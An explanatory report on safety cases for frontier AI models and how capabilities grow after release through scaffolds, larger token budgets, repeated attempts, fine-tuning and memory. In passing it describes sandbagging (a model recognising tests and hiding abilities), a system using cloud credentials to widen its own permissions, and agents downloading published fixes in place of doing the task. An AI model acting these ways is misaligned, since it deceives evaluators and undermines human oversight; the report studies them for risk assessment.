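# Keeping the safety argument for a deployed frontier AI model current as its capabilities change

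## What is a safety argument for a deployed model, and why does it go out of date?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. Its developer may offer it through a website or a programming interface, or publish its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Whoever makes the model available, called the deployer, must first decide that the risks are acceptable. A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence behind that decision. For frontier models, it mostly concerns severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over the model.

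A safety case is a safety argument written out as linked claims, inferences and evidence, so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a Ministry of Defence definition that requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The conclusion therefore holds only under the stated conditions, which change after the model is released.

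### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims, and the evidence supports the smallest ones. The scope is the system, safeguards, users and period of time that the case covers. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe unless the case persuades them otherwise.

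Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an example about cyberattacks. Cut down to a single branch, it runs as follows:

- Top claim: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
- Sub-claim: the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
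- Lower sub-claim: on a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system, the model does no better than an apprentice-level threshold allows.
- Evidence: the test results, a record of how the testers obtained them, and an independent review.

The argument depends heavily on the inferences between these lines. To get from the top claim to the sub-claim, the developer lists the ways the model could contribute to an attack and tests at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage the harder ones. This works only if the list is complete. The developer also replaces a claim about real infrastructure with a similar claim about a set of exercises, which works only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the pass mark matches what a real apprentice can do. Goemans and colleagues write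 each of these conditions into the case as a side-claim.

One side-claim near the bottom, that the testers did not under-elicit the model, matters more than the rest once the model is in use. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. When the threat is a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues expect testers to try many prompts, add tools such as a web browser, fine-tune the model on relevant examples, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan and work through many steps. The testers stop when further effort brings little improvement, but people outside the company go on trying, and some of them have reasons to keep their improvements secret. The template therefore sets a cautious threshold, so that a moderate gain in capability in the real world would not make the model dangerous. *Declare and Justify*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI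 evaluations, calls more generally for developers to state and justify such assumptions openly.

Another branch of the same template concerns novel attacks, which nobody can test for in advance. The evidence here is mostly the developer's commitments to watch for new kinds of attack, revise the case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly if the case is failing. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives no argument connecting this evidence to the claim. The claim is also unusual for a safety claim because it stays true only as long as someone keeps carrying out these commitments.

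### What each kind of argument assumes about capability

The cyber example is an inability argument, which means the model is considered safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets a demanding standard for such arguments. The system must be incapable of the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. It must also stay incapable while it learns or people modify it during the "deployment window", the period the case covers. The paper singles out scaffolds as a weak point, because testers will probably not find the best one for a given task. The developer must argue either that scaffolds will improve too little to matter, or that it can track their progress and reassess.

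In a safeguard argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing harm but claims that protective measures, such as monitoring or limits on access, prevent it. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that it still assumes an upper limit on the model's capability, because the testers who attack the safeguards must do at least as well as the model could. It becomes hard to show that they do when the model approaches the level of human experts. Skilled users raise the same difficulty, since the safeguards have to hold against them too.

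A safety argument can also rest on a model's dispositions. The claim is that the model could cause harm but reliably will not, because of how it behaves, so the argument does not need a ceiling on the model's capabilities. Clymer and colleagues call this trustworthiness. It assumes that behaviour in tests carries over to deployment, and they give two reasons why it may not. Users as a group may put far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. An input too rare to appear in testing can also appear among the much larger number of requests in deployment. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add another kind of argument, deference, in which humans rely on the judgement of AI advisers whose credibility they have already established.

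Marginal-risk arguments work by comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a simple formula, for an organisation that wants one human and one AI system to evaluate bids for contracts in place of two humans:

MR = R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

The claim is that the difference in R between the model and a baseline is acceptable, where R combines several kinds of risk, including reliability, security and fairness. For a frontier model, the baseline might be human performance, the world as it was in 2023, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline.

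This kind of argument reveals little about how capable the model is in absolute terms. It requires only a small gap in risk between the model and a competitor's, and that gap can widen without any change to the model, for instance if the competitor strengthens its safeguards. The gap can also stay small while total risk rises. If each of five successive models adds 2 per cent to the risk of the one before, every release looks minor, but the fifth leaves the risk about 10 per cent higher than at the start. Comparing each release with a baseline from before modern AI would show that increase, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this choice, and its review of company policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. Williams and colleagues add that some harms, such as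 those from bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a company that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's may well increase the total risk.

Early safety cases for frontier models relied on inability partly because developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities and had set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. Writing an inability case mostly meant spelling out reasoning they already used. AISI thought that existing models lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of control, and that capability tests were therefore enough for those risks. There were also no established methods for making other kinds of safety case. Buhl and colleagues expected the reliance on inability to be temporary, since models would eventually cross the thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections of its third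 safety level, ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. A developer in that position can no longer rely on inability and has to argue from its safeguards.

### The weights and the deployed system

In most of these arguments, "the model" is a loose term for the larger system that people use. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, distinguish the model, meaning its weights and architecture, from the system, which also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede a user's request), any scaffold, and any database from which the system retrieves text. Clymer and colleagues also count the people who review flagged outputs as part of the system. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with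 EU law, accept that risk assessment should cover the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The larger boundary requires using the word "capability" more carefully. Sharkey and colleagues define a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do given any tools and opportunities. Its affordances are the tools and opportunities it actually has, such as internet access. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with those affordances, and its reachable capabilities include what it could do after using them to get more. In their example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but with a web browser it could open an online calculator and get the sum. A disposition, or propensity, is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another when it can do both. A model that refuses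 to write harmful text is still able to write it, as jailbreaks demonstrate.

A new affordance increases what a system can do in practice without changing its absolute capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of access to cloud accounts and their credentials, which lets a system allocate resources to itself or widen its own permissions. Without that access, the system can't use the same skill. Text alone can also be enough. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no offensive cyber ability of its own that might gain some when its system prompt contains the manual for an attack tool. In both cases the weights are unchanged, but a safety argument that was sound before may no longer be. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine any proposal to expand a system's affordances, however well the developer tested the model beforehand.

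### Four kinds of change

After release, a safety argument can lose its footing in four ways.

| What changes | Example | Do the weights change? | Was the argument already wrong at release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed system can do more | The deployer trains the model further or adds a tool | Only with further training | No |
| People learn that it could always do more | A user finds a prompt or scaffold that the testers missed | No | Yes |
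| Safeguards weaken | A jailbreak spreads, or the deployer loosens a filter | Usually not | Yes for the jailbreak, no for the filter |
| The surroundings change | New users, new attack methods, a different baseline | No | No |

The deployer usually causes the first kind of change itself, so it can anticipate it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which contains the European chapter, lists ways a model's capabilities or affordances can change materially, including further training, additional tools and more computing power at the time of use.

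A discovery is more awkward to handle than a change to the product, because it shows that the safety argument was already mistaken while the product stayed the same. The deployer then has to ask what people may have done with the model before the discovery. It doesn't face that question when it adds a tool on a known date.

Whether an event counts as a gain or a discovery depends on what the argument claimed. An inability argument claims that the model lacks a dangerous capability in every realistic setting, so a scaffold that a stranger writes six months after release and that gives the model this capability suggests that the claim was too strong from the start. An argument limited to the deployer's own chat product may stay true until the deployer builds that scaffold into the product. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods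 for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly when a model's capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems that other companies build around it. For many arguments, it will therefore be hard to tell a gain from a discovery.

A written safety case can be used to check safeguards after release. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues imagine a response team that finds a jailbreak on social media and checks the safety case written for the release to see whether it allowed for such an event or whether the safeguards need work. Changes in the model's surroundings are the easiest to miss, because they may leave no trace in the deployer's own systems. They include growth in the number of users and shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders. Such changes can also help the deployer, as when defenders fix weaknesses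 that were a concern in the safety case.

### Why updating stayed an open question

Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to revise a safety case at regular intervals and after events such as a new jailbreak or a significant enhancement. Their sketch of a case includes one buffer for a year of expected gains from scaffolds and prompting and another for further training. It requires a new case once those buffers are used up.

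They left it to later research to work out exactly when and how to update, and suggested that software and autonomous vehicles might offer lessons. The sketch shows why this gap matters, because somebody has to forecast a year of gains and then notice when the real gains have exceeded the forecast. Buhl and colleagues listed how to treat post-release enhancements among the unsolved problems of inability arguments. They also considered early safety cases experimental, and without an agreed method for writing a safety case, there was little basis for rules on updating one.

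Feakins and colleagues see a more basic problem. They argue that safety engineers develop a case from the first design until the system is retired, whereas most researchers working on frontier AI ask whether a finished model is safe to release. This is a fair criticism of the field's emphasis, but the early papers did address the period after release. Clymer and colleagues recommended that auditors keep checking whether a case still holds and revoke certification when it does not, and Goemans and colleagues included monitoring and a procedure for revision. These proposals lacked detail, however. In the template, for example, the revision procedure is a policy document that the developer would attach.

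### Who can revise what

A developer that runs the model on its own servers has the most options. It can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, tighten filters, remove tools, restrict access or switch the model off, then change the written safety argument to match.

A downstream deployer, a company that builds on another company's model, chooses its own scaffold, tools and customers and can add its own safeguards, but it ordinarily cannot alter the original model. It may unknowingly have taken the system outside the conditions that the developer's case covers, which is one reason Buhl and colleagues want the scope set out in full. Revising the case then requires both the developer's detailed test results and the downstream deployer's knowledge of what the system can now reach. Signatories of the European chapter recognise that cooperating with such companies is important and may require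 agreements to share information.

Once a model's weights have been released for download, the developer cannot revise the copies in circulation. It can correct its written safety argument, warn users and publish a safer version, but Goemans and colleagues observe that it cannot effectively take the model offline, because other people can copy and redistribute it. Monitoring may also fail to catch harm from those copies in time. Safeguards on the developer's servers do not protect downloaded copies, and other people may be able to remove the refusals the model learned in training. The safety argument made at release therefore has to hold even when the model is used with tools and scaffolds that do not yet exist, and Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight in such cases. Sharkey and colleagues propose that developers give access to trusted evaluators first and widen it in stages, with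 an audit before each stage, and publish the weights only after an audit has shown the risks to be sufficiently small.

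## How can a model gain capabilities after release?

A released model's weights usually stay the same until the developer replaces them, but people still get the model to do more over time by writing better prompts, building scaffolds, connecting tools, letting it work for longer, having it repeat a task many times, training it further or giving it a memory. Most of these methods cost very little compared with training a new model, and customers and other outsiders can use many of them as easily as the developer can.

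### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a prompt that adds five points on a coding test with a tool that adds ten on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such improvements into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement is

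CEG = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the enhancement. If giving a model a web browser improves its performance as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser's CEG is 5.

The figures came from other researchers' published results. Toolformer, for example, is a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On mathematics and factual questions it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the CEG on those tests was above 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the original training. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a CEG above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. However, some techniques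 made each use of the model take a hundred or more times as much compute.

These estimates are rough, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single one. Many are lower bounds. Each CEG also applies to only one benchmark. More training tends to help with everything, but a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic and does little for translation.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimated CEG more carefully, using controlled experiments, but for choices made during initial training, such as the optimiser. Most of these choices gave a gain of less than 2x, and together they gave less than 10x. Nobody can change them in a finished model, so the results aren't evidence for or against the 2023 figures. Most of the recent measurements below are simpler. They compare the same model with and without an enhancement, or a small enhanced model with a larger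 one that lacks the enhancement.

### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

A model's prompt affects which of its abilities it applies. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how far an attacker could improve one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, without outside help. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises from a competition for high-school students. In the most effective of the five methods tested, the model read the record of each failed attempt and rewrote its own instructions for the next one. With less than $36 of computing, the attacker could raise the success rate by more than 40 per cent relative to a baseline of 58 per cent.

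The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the baseline had one attempt at each task and the improved agent had several. But prompt refinement also beat simply repeating the task the same number of times, so the better prompts account for part of the gain.

Scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses, control what the model sees at each step, which tools it can call and what happens when something goes wrong. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The model scored 45.9 per cent in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

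A difference that size may be partly chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that ten runs of one unchanged set-up on a related benchmark differed by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on about 13 per cent of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same set-up. No scaffold was consistently best, though some pairings of model and scaffold showed larger gaps. One scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

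All three scaffolds were mature products, so this does not show that scaffolds are unimportant. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent when its developers had barely connected it to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent when they had fully connected it. The large gains seem to come from replacing a poor scaffold with a competent one. A safety argument is therefore most vulnerable to later gains when the testers used a poor scaffold.

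Software can now do much of the work of improving a scaffold. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, had a coding agent read earlier versions of a scaffold, along with their scores and records of failure, and write better versions. On LawBench, where the task was to predict the charges in legal cases, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate by 25 points. The smaller model then scored 16 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about six times as many parameters, did in its original scaffold.

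The advantage disappeared when the models had 64 attempts at each task. The small model then solved 56 per cent of the tasks at least once, and the large one solved 60 per cent. Most of the single-attempt gain came from tasks that the small model could already solve occasionally, and only seven tasks were newly solved. A single CEG figure would hide this, because the enhancement looks worth more than switching to a much larger model when measured on one attempt, but less when measured on 64. The change still matters for misuse, because an ability that used to work once in dozens of tries is much more useful when it works most of the time.

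Scaffolds may also add abilities that the model does not have alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to match, without a scaffold, what other models did with one. Models of the same size fell short, although larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap. The paper also proves, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that a scaffold that runs a search can solve problems that a certain class of models, limited to brief reasoning, cannot.

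A tool helps only if the model uses it well. One question Kim and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was who produced the film *Blow Out*. Answering it took two searches of a text collection. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the relevant passage in 128 runs. With the same model and search engine, the improved scaffold searched for the person identified in the first search, found the passage 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

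A new tool can also let a model complete a task without the skill it would otherwise need. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution to the software fault they were supposed to repair in 71 per cent of trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access, which suits a test of programming skill but not an assessment of a product with web access.

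### More computation per task

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, each of which takes computation. Evaluators usually measure that computation in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop the run when it reaches a fixed budget. A larger budget lets the agent explore further, check its work and recover from mistakes. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) has to summarise earlier steps as it goes.

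AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that larger token budgets have large effects on models' performance on cyber tasks. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task the model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

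Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first, and these may well be the tasks that matter most to the safety argument. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI with the security company Irregular, about 8 per cent of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with one target may need to pay for only a few such runs, whereas evaluators have to pay for several runs of each task across a range of tasks.

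### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails at a task may still succeed if someone tries often enough. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. If each attempt has the same probability of success p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

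Suppose testers try a dangerous task 50 times and the model fails every time. The table shows how likely that result is for different values of p, and how likely the model is to succeed at least once if a user tries 500 times.

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | Chance of 0 successes in 50 attempts | Chance of at least 1 success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 39% |
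| 0.5% | 78% | 92% |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |
| 5.8% | 5% | Almost 100% |

A model with p = 0.5 per cent would therefore pass this test about 78 per cent of the time, even though the user would almost certainly succeed. The 50 failures do set an upper limit on p. If p were above about 6 per cent, 50 straight failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 6 per cent.

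Testers would need about 600 failures in a row to lower the limit to 0.5 per cent, and about 29,000 to show with the same confidence that a user with 500 tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of success. That many tests are rarely practical, so an argument that rests on 0 successes in 50 tries needs other support.

The formula applies to repeated attempts at one task, and an average over many tasks behaves differently. Suppose that half of a set of tasks have p = 1 per cent and the other half are impossible for the model. The average is 0.5 per cent, for which the formula gives 92 per cent success after 500 attempts, but 500 attempts at each task would solve only about half of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics problems and jailbreaks. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially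 with more attempts, but a tail of very hard problems made the average improve much more slowly. They also note that a small sample cannot distinguish between very low success rates.

Kazdan and colleagues try to address this by estimating how p varies across the problems and using more of the attempts on the hardest ones. Their forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. But the method needs some successes. If the model has failed at everything, the data give little indication of which tasks are nearly possible and which are hopeless.

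Attempts are often not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure, as in the prompt-refinement experiment, has a better chance on the next try, so the formula underestimates the chance of success. The target may also react, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords, and this can limit the attacker to a few attempts, or to one. Wei and colleagues call such environments stateful and contrast them with tasks like analysing a program on the attacker's own computer, where every attempt can start afresh.

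The attacker must also recognise a success. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.5 per cent of succeeding, 500 attempts produce two or three correct results on average, among nearly 500 wrong ones. Success is often easy to recognise in cybersecurity, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. Someone with 500 versions of a laboratory procedure might have to carry them out to learn which one works. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the share of problems solved keeps rising with more samples if a perfect checker picks out the right answers, but the gains tend to level off when the choice depends on a majority vote or another model's scores.

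In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, comparing one long attempt at each task with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With ten attempts, the success rate rose from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where success meant scoring above the median for all answers. A user would not necessarily know which of the ten answers to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer in a run, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

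### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Customers can do it when a developer offers it as a service, and anyone with suitable hardware can do it to a model whose weights are public. The user collects examples of good performance and trains the model to produce more like them.

A model may gain capabilities from training on very few examples. Wei and colleagues ran their model once on 54 practice exercises, kept the 33 successful runs and trained it on those. The trained model did better than the original on 36 new exercises, however many attempts it had. Training for twice as long made the model's answers less varied, which helped on the first attempt at the practice exercises but hurt when it had many attempts. Such gains may not carry over to a different scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another.

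Before releasing the weights of its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how capable fine-tuning could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reached the same conclusion about the larger version, even though the company had used its own advanced training methods.

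This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because OpenAI probably had more skill and computing power than most people who would download it. But it cannot account for methods invented later. Kim and colleagues' 2026 scaffold raised the smaller gpt-oss model's score on a legal task by 25 points, more than a year after the model's release. Legal prediction is not a dangerous capability, but the example shows that an old open model can still gain from new techniques.

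### Memory and learning during use

A system can also improve from its own experience. In the simplest design, the weights stay fixed while the scaffold stores notes from earlier tasks and retrieves them when they seem relevant.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested whether memory improved a model's performance on 97 simulated customer-service tasks for a bank. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each task four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a short rule to its memory. Its success rate averaged 39.7 per cent over the four rounds, compared with 24.8 per cent without memory. For Mistral Large, an open model, feedback on only whether it had succeeded raised the rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times.

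The experiment favours memory because the later rounds repeated the same tasks and the feedback was always right. The researchers also work for a company that sells the memory system. But they found that notes written by one model helped the other, with Mistral Large gaining 22 points from Sonnet 5's notes. A deployer that replaces its model while keeping the memory may therefore give the new model abilities that nobody saw when testing it with an empty memory.

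Memory can also make a model perform worse. In *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes from earlier work raised the scores of three weaker models by 1 to 4 points but lowered those of the two strongest. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 per cent. *REM* suggests that the notes displaced reasoning that would have led the stronger models to the fault unaided. Each model had only one full run, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

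A more radical design, continual learning, updates the model's weights while people are using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this is harder to manage than memory. A deployer can delete a harmful note from memory but can't reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. The updates may also erode the model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights. For instance, if users who object to a refusal usually have good reasons, the model may learn to give in to anyone who objects.

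If a model keeps learning after release, a test result describes an earlier version of it. Testing more often would help, but the model could also learn from the tests, and it might simply learn to pass them. A January 2026 article said that frontier models did not yet learn continually at scale. Memory is already in use and raises a milder version of the same problem.

### Where gains level off

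A larger token budget does not always improve a model's performance. McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at each benchmark's usual token budget with performance at a much larger one, and averaged the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
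| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains at the bottom have different explanations. The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, and AISI reports that performance on them improved by about 25 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varies widely between models.

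According to AISI, extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. Outside feedback can have a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they were not. Extra computation should therefore help less on tasks with slow or unreliable feedback. This somewhat strengthens safety arguments about biological weapons, where much of the feedback comes from physical experiments, though a user who can run those experiments may give the model the results.

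A better scaffold can also add little on hard tasks. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of their hardest multi-step questions. It solved 71 per cent of them at least once with the original scaffold and 71 to 73 per cent with an improved one. A model four times as large solved 78 per cent with the original scaffold. An improved scaffold helped more on hard tasks that involved operating simulated apps, where it raised the share solved from 83 per cent to between 89 and 92 per cent.

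A flat curve shows only that one method has stopped improving results. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold and describe their results as a lower bound on what more computation can achieve. The best method also changes between generations of models. Newer models gained less from splitting a budget over ten attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse that way than with one long run. Testers who chose repeated short attempts because they suited an older model could therefore underestimate a newer one.

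### Why tests before release understate capability

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test got out of a model and what skilled users can get out of it. Part of this gap arises because users keep experimenting long after testers stop. With enough users, even very rare successes become likely. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, there is about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a million attempts.

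One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve a model's performance, so testers have no obvious point at which to stop. It suggests aiming to match the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. To do that, testers have to judge who the attackers are and what they will be able to afford later.

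Refusals can also lower the score if testers use the version meant for the public. The Google DeepMind paper therefore recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their capabilities. Developers often use a "helpful-only" variant, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests.

Weak scaffolds and small budgets widen the gap further. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models which fail without tools or scaffolds often succeed with better support. Small budgets may widen the gap more for newer models, since AISI found that these gain more from a large budget than older ones did.

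A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Somebody may have trained it to fail certain tests, or it may have learned to recognise tests and act more cautiously during them. Elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model on the task, can reveal some hidden abilities. It is very hard to estimate how much sandbagging contributes to the gap between a model's test results and its actual abilities, because a model that successfully hides an ability produces the same results as one that lacks it.

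Published reports often omit details that would help readers judge the gap. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described several methods, including tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at capture-the-flag exercises, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. By the calculation above, a model that fails all 12 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to 22 per cent per attempt. The institute found no elicitation methods reported for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

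## How quickly do capabilities and risks change after release?

Most published figures on AI progress compare new models with older ones, so they measure the frontier trend, or how fast the best available model improves. A safety argument for one model depends instead on how much that model gains in the months after release, as people find better scaffolds and spend more on running it. If a company releases a new model that doubles the record on a cyber test, the release doesn't make last year's model more capable or weaken its safety argument.

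The frontier trend still affects an existing safety argument indirectly. Competitors' new models shift the baseline of a marginal-risk argument, and newer models can help people get better performance from older ones. For example, Kim and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite a scaffold, and a stronger agent would probably write a better one.

### One model, tested again later

A tester could measure how much a fixed model gains after release by running the same weights on the same tasks at release, then six and twelve months later. The tester would use the best scaffold available each time and report the token budget. Few tests like this have been published. Researchers more often vary the conditions on a single date, which shows how much elicitation matters but not how quickly it improves.

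*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares three scaffolds on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, using the same multi-step tasks for each. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2024 finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that on certain agentic tasks changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. In AISI's experiments with token budgets, one model's time horizon on cyber tasks rose sixfold. That gain can't be given a particular date, because anyone willing to pay for the tokens could have had it on the day of release.

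Kim and colleagues come closer to a comparison between dates, because they improved a scaffold for gpt-oss more than a year after the model's release. But they measured the gain relative to their starting scaffold, which may not have been the best one available at release, so some of the gain may have been achievable then.

AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small corporate network with no active defenders. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that the first version finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had solved before. With only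 ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would show a gap as large as the one on "The Last Ones" more than one time in ten.

The later round tested a newer checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from later in training, under the same model name. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the weaker checkpoint was internal and the stronger one was the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. AISI's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one those organisations received, and the improvement between rounds is not evidence of gains after release.

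*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) sets out a better experiment for coding agents. The tester keeps the model fixed and gives it four scaffolds in turn:

- no tools;
- the ability to run tests;
- the ability to search for and retrieve code as well;
- the ability to write its own tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

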